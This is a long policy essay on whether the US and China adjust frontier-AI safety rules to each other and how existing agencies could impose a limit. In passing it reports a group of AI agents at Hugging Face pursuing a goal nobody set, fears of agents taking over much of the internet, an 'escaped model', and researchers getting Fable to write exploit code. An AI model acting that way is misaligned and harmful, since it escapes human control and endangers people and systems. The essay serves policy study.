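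American law has made the leading companies' safety practices easier to see, but it has not clearly made them stricter. Chinese law has not even made such practices easier to see. A Chinese company that set a threshold for holding back a model would be going beyond both Chinese law and the industry's 2024 pledge.

### How weak rules could still matter

Even rules that stop nothing today could make later restraint easier by creating records, duties and habits. California's suit against OpenAI gives this view some support. The attorney general accuses the company of deceiving the public about its safety practices, and he can make that case only by comparing its conduct with its statements. SB 53 requires large developers to keep publishing such statements, so they can no longer protect themselves by saying nothing. However, OpenAI made many safety promises when no law required them, so the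 state might have been able to bring the same case without SB 53.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how a company's promise can become a legal duty. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of ignoring its framework in February, the company had to explain why extra safeguards did not apply. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets". Low requirements can still be useful if companies get used to meeting them. Staff who must write down a threshold, test for it and report to directors may find it easier to object when managers want to ignore the result.

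China's filing system may also build habits, since hundreds of companies now expect to test a service and show officials the results before launch. But they mostly test for forbidden content, and it is uncertain how much that habit would carry over to testing for hacking or biological weapons.

The optimistic view would have better support if a company wanted to release a model, found that its framework required more safeguards, and waited because breaking the framework was illegal. Internal messages disclosed in a lawsuit could show this. Researchers could also check whether companies covered by SB 53 hold more firmly to their danger thresholds than similar companies below the $500 million revenue line. From 2028, the Illinois audits will show whether auditors find broken promises and whether developers then correct them. In China, the equivalent would be the CAC refusing to accept a popular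 chatbot because its model gave useful help with a pathogen.

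## Whether either government adjusts its rules to the other's

Even weak rules could be a form of coordination if each government set them partly in response to the other's. Evidence of this would be a change that officials in one country made to its rules because the other country had changed its own.

### Signs of a response

One sign that a government is adjusting its rules to the other's would be an official citing the rival's restraint as a reason for restraint at home. Another would be a new limit in one country soon after a similar limit in the other, as when Gorbachev announced nuclear cuts eight days after Bush did in 1991. A third would be an offer that depends on a reply, such as Eisenhower's 1958 offer to suspend nuclear testing. Each sign can mislead on its own, because officials say things for effect, two rules can appear in the same month by chance, and a government can make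 an offer because it expects the other side to refuse.

Fear of each other's lighter rules could also drive both countries to deregulate. That would be bad for safety, but it would show that both governments respond to each other, which mutual restraint also requires.

Lawyers and economists use the term "regulatory competition" for governments setting rules based partly on the business or power they could lose to places with different ones. This competition can make rules stricter as well as looser. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described a "California effect", in which carmakers that already had to meet California's strict emission standards had less reason to oppose the same standards elsewhere. The effect occurs only when companies badly want to sell in the stricter market. The leading American AI companies don't offer their models in mainland China, so Chinese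 rules give them no reason to support similar rules at home.

### Mutually assured deregulation

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks that competition is weakening the rules on both sides. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he attributes this to the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that an extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight, so a country should win the race first and deal with safety afterwards. If both governments act on this belief, each removes safeguards for fear of the other and both end up more exposed.

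Most of the evidence about Washington comes from statements by politicians and companies. When President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, the White House called the order's requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Supporters of the ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that the United States would lose to China without it. OpenAI told the government that state rules might undermine national security, and said the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models.

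Abiri's evidence about Beijing consists of speeches and one revised rule. Xi has told officials since 2018 to take the high ground in core AI technologies. The April 2023 draft of the Interim Measures on generative AI would have imposed blanket licensing and an unrealistic accuracy requirement. The final version, from July, dropped both. Angela Huyue Zhang, another legal scholar, argues that such leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Abiri concedes that the Chinese evidence is circumstantial, because Beijing makes policy in private, and that the easing was narrow and left the rules on political content in place.

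Abiri then argues that deregulating to win makes sense only if three assumptions are all true:

- **The lead lasts.** Abiri thinks it doesn't. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. This happened although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power.
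- **Safety rules slow companies down by enough to matter.** Abiri thinks that good rules often cost little and can help, because they reduce uncertainty. Much of the research concerns environmental law, where one review found that effects on competitiveness were generally small.
- **Getting there first makes a country safer.** Abiri answers that fast, lightly supervised development also makes cyberattacks and biological weapons easier, and eventually could produce systems that nobody controls.

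The first assumption is harder to dismiss now than in 2025 because newer tests show a larger American lead. That lead is still only months, but it could matter a great deal if AI systems started to build their successors. Abiri accepts that the value of a short lead depends on what a country can do with it.

The record since 2025 mostly supports Abiri on the second assumption, since SB 53 is not known to have delayed any release. But it doesn't help anyone who wants stricter rules, because a rule meant to slow development would burden developers by design, and research on rules that impose little burden is of little use in judging that case.

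Abiri's evidence is weakest as proof that the two governments react to each other's rules. The American statements above are about China's ambition and growing ability. None includes a claim that China had relaxed a safety rule, and Cruz's example of bad regulation was European. China's easing of its rules in July 2023 can't have been a response to American deregulation, because Washington was then moving towards more oversight, with the White House commitments that same month and Biden's order in October. Beijing may well have eased its rules to help Chinese companies catch up with ChatGPT, which would be a response to an American product.

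A simple model shows what a response to the rules themselves would look like. Suppose each government's strictness, on an invented scale, is 2 points for its own reasons plus half of its rival's strictness:

A = 2 + ½C and C = 2 + ½A, so A = C = 4.

If an American election reduces the first number for the United States from 2 to 1, American strictness falls to about 2.7. Chinese strictness falls from 4 to about 3.3, although nothing has changed in Chinese politics. The loosening stops there because each side copies only half of the other's change, so mutual deregulation needn't end with no rules at all. But the model does predict that China will loosen after America does.

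China mostly tightened its rules in the year after Trump revoked Biden's order. It introduced labelling rules, a national standard for the filing tests and larger fines under the Cybersecurity Law. The State Council did leave the general AI law out of its 2025 plan, which fits the prediction, but this is weak evidence compared with the new rules.

The American record is mixed too. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, despite the warnings about China, and California enacted SB 53 that September. Fear of China is a well-documented argument against new American rules, but it is much harder to tell how many rules it has prevented, because there is no record of bills that nobody introduced.

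### Amodei's proposal to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American company Anthropic, published an essay calling for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. The proposal tested how both governments would react to the idea of slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the break-in at Hugging Face had shown how a large group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had set them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

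"Pacing", as Amodei uses the word, doesn't mean stopping. Companies would go on training models but would take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require the same of its competitors.
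2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step resembles one of Osgood's unilateral initiatives, but Anthropic addressed it to other companies, not China. Only the third step would need a reply from China. Amodei also warned that America's ability to slow down would "be limited by the lead" its companies had over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. To protect that lead, he wanted tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on Chinese distillation of American models.

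Some arithmetic shows why the lead matters so much to the plan. Suppose American developers are L months ahead and slow down to a fraction s of their normal pace, while Chinese developers continue at full speed. The lead shrinks by 1 − s months every month, so it lasts for L ÷ (1 − s) months. The delay that the Americans build up in that time is

(1 − s) × L ÷ (1 − s) = L.

If the United States had a six-month lead and worked at half speed, China would catch up after a year. At three-quarters speed, it would catch up after two years. The total delay is six months in both cases. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models become critically dangerous. On these assumptions, the United States could get that only by widening its lead or persuading China to slow down as well. It could delay for longer than six months if Chinese progress depends heavily on copying American models,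 as tilmanr and Schaeffer suggested it might.

From China's perspective, the export controls that would give the United States room to slow down are the part of the plan that holds China back. China would also have to accept them before the two countries had agreed on a common limit.

Trump opposed the idea within days. The opinion piece *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) welcomed his "storm of Truth Social posts" about winning the race. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf agrees that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the company that is winning the race set its speed, especially while it prepares to go public.

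The American government never offered to slow down. Chinese officials were replying to a businessman whose plan their American counterpart had attacked, so a refusal from them can't show how they would have answered an offer from Washington.

### How China replied

The first official replies were hostile. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (2026), Sheehan and Zhuang report that a foreign ministry spokesperson called the essay "fearmongering". The nationalist state newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War script" with many provisions for containing China. Later editorials in Global Times and China Daily said Amodei wanted to hold Chinese companies back with export controls and then use the lead to build a global safety system without China. They also accused American companies of invoking China to justify their enormous spending and to keep out competitors at home.

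Some American commentators concluded that China had rejected any cooperation on safety. Sheehan and Zhuang disagree, because the official attacks were overwhelmingly about how Amodei described China and only touched on pacing. They also note that earlier in the summer, in June and July, Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies had said that safety might require slower development. Mainstream Chinese media covered some of these statements, and the government didn't attack them.

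Amodei's essay kept the same basic idea but added hostile passages about China, so the comparison supports the view that the export controls and the language about the Communist Party provoked much of the reaction. The essay was also more detailed and got far more attention, which could explain some of the difference.

Outside government, Sheehan and Zhuang found mostly scepticism. Some Chinese technology writers doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown could work. These are also the main doubts in the United States. In private conversations, some influential people in Chinese AI policy said they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one possible response, but Sheehan and Zhuang write that the wider community is "in no way embracing pacing".

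Readers can't check private conversations. Sheehan has also long argued for more contact with China on AI safety, so he has some reason to notice signs of openness. Even if the finding is right, it describes advisers and technologists, and no Chinese official is on record saying that China would slow down if the United States did.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined US legislation based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. He still wants the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", the combination that Chinese state media had objected to. He rejects a complete pause, partly because he believes authoritarian countries must not build powerful AI first.

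### The Qiushi article

On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published a much stronger warning about AI. jacquesthibs reports that the article described an "intelligence explosion", in which AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Some Chinese readers take the Chinese term, 智能爆发, to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

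Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication. Others may read it as the journal's own opinion. *Qiushi* regularly prints Xi's speeches, which state policy, but it also prints essays and commentary that carry less weight. An article there shows that the party's editors find the subject acceptable and perhaps important, but not that any ministry has orders to act.

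The official Chinese account of Xi's meeting with Trump three days later, on 19 November, gives some reason for caution. It says Xi called for AI to stay under human control, much as he had in September, but doesn't mention human survival. This doesn't settle the matter, because a summit is a poor place to announce a new doctrine. A warning about human survival in a Politburo statement or a binding CAC rule would be much better evidence of a change in policy.

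According to jacquesthibs, the article also did not call for a slowdown. Some Chinese developers are openly pursuing AI that improves itself. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". If Beijing restrained such work because of the danger the journal described, that would be independent restraint, motivated by fear of AI.

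According to a commentary from Tsinghua University, the two countries are beginning to converge on the importance of AI safety. It cites leaders of AI companies in both countries who now speak more openly about artificial general intelligence. Both groups are watching the same technology improve, which may be another common cause of the convergence.

### The summits in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

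Trump and Xi discussed AI at three meetings between May and November 2026. What the two sides said about each meeting differs:

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May | Talks on "AI protocols" to keep models away from non-state actors | A "constructive exchange" and an agreement to start an intergovernmental dialogue |
| Washington, 24–26 September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November, and an incident channel | The dialogue and a channel for "AI incidents"; Xi said AI must develop under human control |
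| Shenzhen, 19 November | "Joint guardrails"; humans involved in major military decisions | The two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep it under human control |

The May meeting ended a two-year freeze on direct talks about AI safety, according to the newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Treasury Secretary Bessent listed the planned AI talks among the visit's three most important achievements. In remarks reproduced in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, he said the two countries would work out best practices to keep non-state actors from getting the models. On American rules, he said the government didn't want to "stifle innovation" and that everything the companies had done was voluntary.

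The Chinese government described the purpose of the dialogue in much vaguer terms. A foreign ministry spokesperson quoted in Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* said the dialogue should make AI contribute more to human civilisation and the common welfare. Some American specialists argued that the United States had to keep or tighten its chip controls for a safety dialogue to work, while others argued that it had to loosen them.

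The chip dispute had been growing before the leaders met. A commentary from Fudan University notes that the White House had just issued a memorandum accusing foreign actors, mostly based in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. By late summer, details were scarce and trust was low, according to *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, advice on the talks by Kimmel, a former American diplomat. Chinese state media complained that the United States had confused AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

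There were some smaller signs of agreement. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety* reports that both countries signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies at a G20 meeting in North Carolina shortly before the September talks. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also met China's science minister there.

Neither government announced a change to its domestic safety rules at the Washington summit. The summit launched the dialogue but left competition over technology unresolved, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to adopt the term "super intelligence", which The Korea Times'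 *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) lists alongside the incident channel.

Three days after Xi left, Trump and six technology companies announced new safety promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

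The accord's origin is more likely domestic, although its date makes it look like a result of the summit. Two weeks earlier, after a summer of accidents at American companies, Amodei had proposed giving outside evaluators access like that of employees. In November he wrote that the accord called for similar steps across the industry. Nothing in these accounts indicates that the promises depend on what Chinese companies do, and Beijing is not known to have asked its own developers for similar promises in return.

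### "Joint guardrails" and the same week's refusals

Trump's remark after Shenzhen that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails" comes closest to a declaration of mutual restraint. He didn't say whether these would apply to companies, armies or criminals.

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) contains no such promise. It reports that Xi said the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" to guard against the security risks of AI, and that Trump called for more cooperation in areas including super intelligence, farm products and energy. The two accounts don't contradict each other, but only the American one describes an agreement.

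Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be allowed to take major military action by itself. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying this had "nothing to do with competition". If the Chinese government confirms it, the agreement would go well beyond the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. "A human must decide" is the kind of simple rule that Schelling thought rivals could settle on, although neither army could easily check whether the other was following it.

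However, it would restrain generals but not AI developers. AsiaOne reports that Bessent wanted American companies to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The Commerce Department had announced its latest chip restrictions three days before the leaders met.

Trump also spoke against international rules during the same trip. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that he warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety. Trump's position makes it unlikely that "guardrails" meant a binding limit on American companies, though he could consistently refuse global rules and still want a private arrangement with one rival. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the promise in writing.

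### Which responses concern safety rules

Sorting the possible responses by the strength of the evidence and by what they change leaves very little that concerns domestic safety rules:

| Possible response | Evidence | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| American politicians oppose rules for fear of losing to China | Documented in their own statements | Domestic rules, but the reason is China's ability, not its rules |
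| China eased its draft rules in 2023 to help its companies compete | Inferred from the revised text | Domestic rules |
| China proposed limits on model exports after Washington restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models | Inferred from timing and some shared details | Exports |
| Both governments agreed to talk about AI and report incidents | Documented by both | Communication |
| Both agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions | Documented only by American officials | Military use |
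| Both agreed to "joint guardrails" | Trump's remark only | Unknown |

No entry shows a government tightening a safety rule for its own developers because the other had done so. The lack of such an entry is stronger evidence about the United States than about China, because American legislators debate in public. A senator who wanted a stricter law would have reason to mention that China already tests chatbots before launch, to rebut the claim that regulation would put China ahead. Yet the American statements collected here treat China almost entirely as a competitor to beat. Chinese officials could be considering American rules in private, and outsiders would know only if a published rule or speech revealed it.

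The two governments watch each other and react quickly when a measure affects trade or access to technology. China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay within days, largely because the essay called for tighter chip controls. China has made no comparable response to California's SB 53, which had been in force for more than eight months by then.

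## How existing agencies and laws could impose a frontier limit

A government that decided to hold back its country's most capable models would have to start with its existing agencies and laws. China's internet regulator can keep a chatbot off the Chinese market, but China has no official body responsible for judging how dangerous a model is. The United States has such a body, but the government's only quick way to stop a company is an export law meant for goods and technology going abroad.

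### Six parts of a working limit

A limit needs a legal threshold that defines which models it covers, and a way to measure whether a model has crossed it. Officials need notice before a company trains or releases such a model, and the power to stop the company. Inspectors have to check that it has stopped. The limit also needs a rule for resuming, because a company that sees no way to resume will put its effort into litigation and lobbying.

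| Part | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Legal trigger | A public launch; the draft export catalogue would add compute, size and rank | 10²⁶ FLOP in three state laws; no binding federal trigger |
| Measurement | Companies test themselves against TC260's standard, which has no test for frontier risks | CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) test models, mostly by agreement |
| Notice | To the CAC before a public launch; to MOFCOM before an export | To the public at release; to state agencies in summaries of internal risks |
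| Power to halt | The CAC can refuse a filing | Commerce can demand licences for foreign users; a court can issue an injunction |
| Inspection | The CAC can make public providers explain their data and algorithms | State subpoenas; Illinois audits from 2028; voluntary outside evaluators |
| Rule for resuming | A company can fix the fault and apply again, but no standard covers frontier risks | None |

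Neither country now requires notice before training. Biden's 2023 executive order did, by requiring reports on planned training runs as well as current ones. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, and a later president could try the same route as long as Congress keeps the act's temporary powers in force. That would give the government information about training runs, but it wouldn't clearly let the government stop one.

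### China's filing gate and emergency system

The CAC could turn its filing procedure into a frontier limit mainly by changing what companies have to submit. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), from universities in China, the United States and Britain, work out how in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, which first circulated in November 2025. They start from the four phases into which China's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of a disaster, and fit measures for AI into each:

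| Phase | Example for earthquakes | Proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Building codes | Companies set danger thresholds and plan safeguards for each one |
| Monitoring and early warning | Seismometers | Regular tests for dangerous abilities; a watch for suspicious queries |
| Response and rescue | Rescue teams | Companies cut off access to the model, including their own staff's, and tell regulators |
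| Recovery and reconstruction | Inquiries and rebuilding | Investigations that don't assign blame; rehearsals based on past incidents |

A frontier safety policy, which California calls a framework, centers on promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will first do Y". Zhang and colleagues think such policies would serve the first two phases, and they propose two changes to the filing procedure. A provider would have to submit a policy along with its training-data records. The policy would name several danger thresholds above the current model's abilities and the safeguards for each. The model would also have to pass tests for catastrophic risks, in addition to the 31 risks already covered, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests could be used for this. Regulators could let companies choose their own thresholds, as California does, or prescribe the safeguards themselves.

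This wouldn't need a new law, although Zhang and colleagues would welcome one as a firmer basis. The main weakness is timing, because a company files only when it wants to launch. Thresholds set above the current model's abilities would help a little, since the CAC would know what a company had promised for its next model before training began.

Zhang and colleagues also admit that the policies work only for dangers that people have foreseen and can test for, and that companies checking themselves may leave things out. Chinese companies would start from a low base. A Concordia AI survey found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations. Three Chinese companies signed the Seoul commitments, two of them after the summit, but none had published the safety framework it promised.

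China's emergency system might let the government halt models that are never released to the public. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, as a subject for monitoring and prevention. In September 2025, TC260 issued a guide for providers that sorts AI incidents into ten types and four levels of severity. In many kinds of emergency, the Emergency Response Law lets governments restrict the use of equipment and suspend business activities that could make the harm worse. These powers might well cover a data centre running an escaped model, but they probably wouldn't cover a worrying test score in a laboratory, because no incident has occurred yet.

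Export licensing could cover the gap the filing procedure leaves for published weights. Companies currently only have to register, but if the draft catalogue takes effect, MOFCOM could stop granting automatic licences to open releases above a danger threshold.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has already forced a company to withdraw commercial models. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Both models were off for everyone by midnight. A US official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 13 June 2026). In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) calls the action the first use of export controls to restrict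 access to an AI model.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Commerce does not consult the public first. It has often used such letters to block chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security found no precedent for one that covered every foreign national.

The legal basis was weak. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to all foreigners. A harder question is whether answering a foreigner's prompt exports anything. The model's weights stay on the company's servers, and Commerce said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology doesn't count as releasing it. Commerce's rules also let a company show a foreigner in the United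 States the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer with enough time could work out the design from it. That weakens any argument that answering prompts is an export because foreign users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. Rozenshtein adds that the House passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered it. An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and the question was still unsettled in late July.

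The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable point out software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said this amounted to a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that every other model it tried could write the same code, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If it's right, the order denied attackers nothing they couldn't get from a Chinese model.

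Commerce published no conditions for lifting the order, so Anthropic negotiated its removal. Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing, and computing power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then withdrew the controls.

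The department has less power than the episode suggests. Lutnick's letter affected American users only because Anthropic couldn't tell them from foreigners. A company that checked its users' citizenship could keep selling a restricted model to Americans, and its American staff could keep using the model to build the next one.

### CAISI's thirty testers

CAISI is the obvious agency to measure models against a limit, but it is very small. Rasser (2026), a vice president at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that it has about 30 staff and has received roughly $30 million since 2024, about a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. It has still completed more than 40 evaluations. One outside estimate is that a properly equipped CAISI would cost $84 million a year. The Institute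 for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that a federal gate would bind only as far as CAISI could keep up with releases.

Rasser would turn CAISI into an independent agency with a 30-day review before each frontier release. If someone reported an acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then impose a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency confirmed the danger in writing within 30 days. The remedies would also come in steps:

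- a patch and monitoring for a narrow way around the safeguards;
- narrower access and better logging for a moderate risk of misuse;
- temporary restrictions for a dangerous ability with weak safeguards;
- an emergency order for an acute threat to national security.

Seventy-two hours could be enough to judge a frontier model because the agency would only be checking one specific claim against results it already had from its ordinary review. This depends on companies having gone through that review, which is voluntary today.

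The state agencies can't fill the gap, because no frontier statute gives them testers or lets them stop a release. California came closest in 2024 with SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. The bill would have banned the release of models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a Board of Frontier Models, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

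### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals before Congress in early December 2026 would let the federal government block a dangerous AI model, a power it lacks. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer. Each would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up tests for advanced models. None would override stricter state laws.

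| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main sponsors** | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| **Stage** | Revised bill | Introduced | Discussion draft |
| **Who tests** | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| **Before release** | No binding federal safety standards | Approval for each advanced model | Models must meet government standards |
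| **Internal use** | Not a main subject | Not a main subject | Testing before a company uses a model itself |
| **Pace of development** | No direct limit | No direct limit | CAISI could cap the growth of capabilities or of what goes into building models |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to supplying all six parts of a limit. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated research. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately, but most of the act would not take effect for 18 months, three times as long as a six-month lead over China.

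The FRONTIER Act has changed a lot since the summer. In July it would have preempted new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, shows that it used the familiar trigger of 10²⁶ FLOP, with stricter tiers for companies that had spent the most on AI development over three years. A spending test is harder to avoid than a revenue test, since a company can spend billions on a model before it sells anything.

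The bills are a long way from becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills die when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to start again in January, when Democrats take control. President Trump could still veto whatever Congress passes.

For now the White House prefers its September accord with six companies. The companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that they set January dates for control standards and board reviews. These measures could provide some of the inspection a limit needs. But the accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), so an auditor who found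 a dangerous model would have no legal order to enforce.

### A shared ceiling on hacking ability

Suppose that in January 2027 the US and Chinese governments decide to hold back models that are too good at hacking. As their test, they choose the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that British and American testers gave Kimi K3 in July. If a model completes the attack in at least half its runs, no company may release it until the developer shows that its safeguards work. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one run in ten, so it would stay on sale.

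Checking whether a model exceeds even this simple limit takes some work. A model with a true success rate of 60% is over the limit, but has about a one-in-six chance of scoring below half in ten runs. In 50 runs, that chance falls to about 6%. Companies will demand the larger number of runs before they accept a ban, and testers will need the staff and computing power to do them.

The two governments would then proceed roughly as follows. The delays are rough estimates.

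| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Fastest legal act** | An instruction to provincial offices to hold any filing that lacks a test result | "Is informed" letters to each developer over the line |
| **Agency** | The CAC | The Commerce Department, using CAISI's results |
| **Delay** | Days | Days |
| **First point of failure** | No official body is ready to run the test | The letters don't cover American users |
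| **Act needed for a lasting limit** | A new filing standard, and a licence rule for published weights | A statute such as the SAFE AI Act |
| **Delay** | Six months to a year | Months to pass, then up to 18 months to start |

In China, the CAC would at first have to rely on companies' own results or borrow testers from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. A company with an approved chatbot might also present its new model as an update, which the standard allows the company to reassess on its own. A developer that didn't care about the Chinese market could skip the filing and publish its weights. Current rules don't allow MOFCOM to refuse that release, though a phone call from Beijing would probably stop it.

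American officials would know sooner which models exceeded the limit, but they couldn't block Americans' access to them. They could ask companies to wait, as OpenAI waited two weeks with GPT-5.6 in the summer. But a single company's refusal can defeat such a request, and a rival country that suspects this has little reason to count the request as restraint.

The difference in speed matters more than any single gap. China could have a rough limit in place within a week, while a binding American one might take two years. China would be holding back alone during that time, which is the worst outcome for a player in an assurance game, so it would probably refuse to start. The American government would also have reason to object, because Chinese law is weakest on open-weight releases, which can't be undone. Both governments would do better to start with a short pause that each can impose within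 days, and to write the lasting rules during it.

Neither set of fast measures would reach training or internal use.

### Laws that depend on the rival's conduct

A government that fears limiting only itself could pass a law whose limits depend on what its rival does, as Congress did with nuclear testing in 1992. American courts have long accepted this kind of statute. The Tariff Act of 1890 let the president end duty-free imports of sugar, coffee and other goods from countries whose duties were unfair to American exports, and the Supreme Court upheld it two years later in *Field v. Clark*. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare appears to make an American limit depend on what China does.

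The 1992 law failed as a restraint on any particular rival because a test by any country lifted the ban entirely. An AI law could avoid both faults by naming China and matching each breach instead of giving up the limit. Take CAISI's ability scale, on which GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A clause might work like this:

1. No American company may release a model that scores above 1,400.
2. If CAISI tests a model released by a Chinese company and it scores higher, say 1,450, the American ceiling rises to 1,450.
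3. The ceiling stays there until another Chinese release exceeds it or Congress changes the law.

The clause would keep the limit from ever putting American companies behind a released Chinese model, and Beijing would know that a breach would gain it very little. The ceiling couldn't go back down if the Chinese model had open weights. The clause also wouldn't cover a model that a Chinese company used only internally, so it suits a limit on releases much better than a limit on research.

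The drafters would have to decide whether the limit stays in force when nobody is sure that China is complying. If the limit lapsed unless the president certified China's compliance every few months, a president who disliked it could end it by doing nothing. If it continued until CAISI found a breach, a secret Chinese breach could leave only American companies restrained. The second design seems better for released models, because testers would find a breach quickly. For training or internal use, where evidence is scarce, Congress would probably insist on the first.

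China could adopt a matching rule faster than the US could pass a statute, because the CAC doesn't need a vote of the legislature. Chinese law already has a precedent for reciprocity in the Export Control Law of 2020, which lets Beijing answer another country's abuse of export controls with equivalent measures. But Chinese officials could also drop a CAC rule more easily than the US could abandon a statute, so Washington would have less reason to rely on it.

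### Censorship, industrial policy and political will

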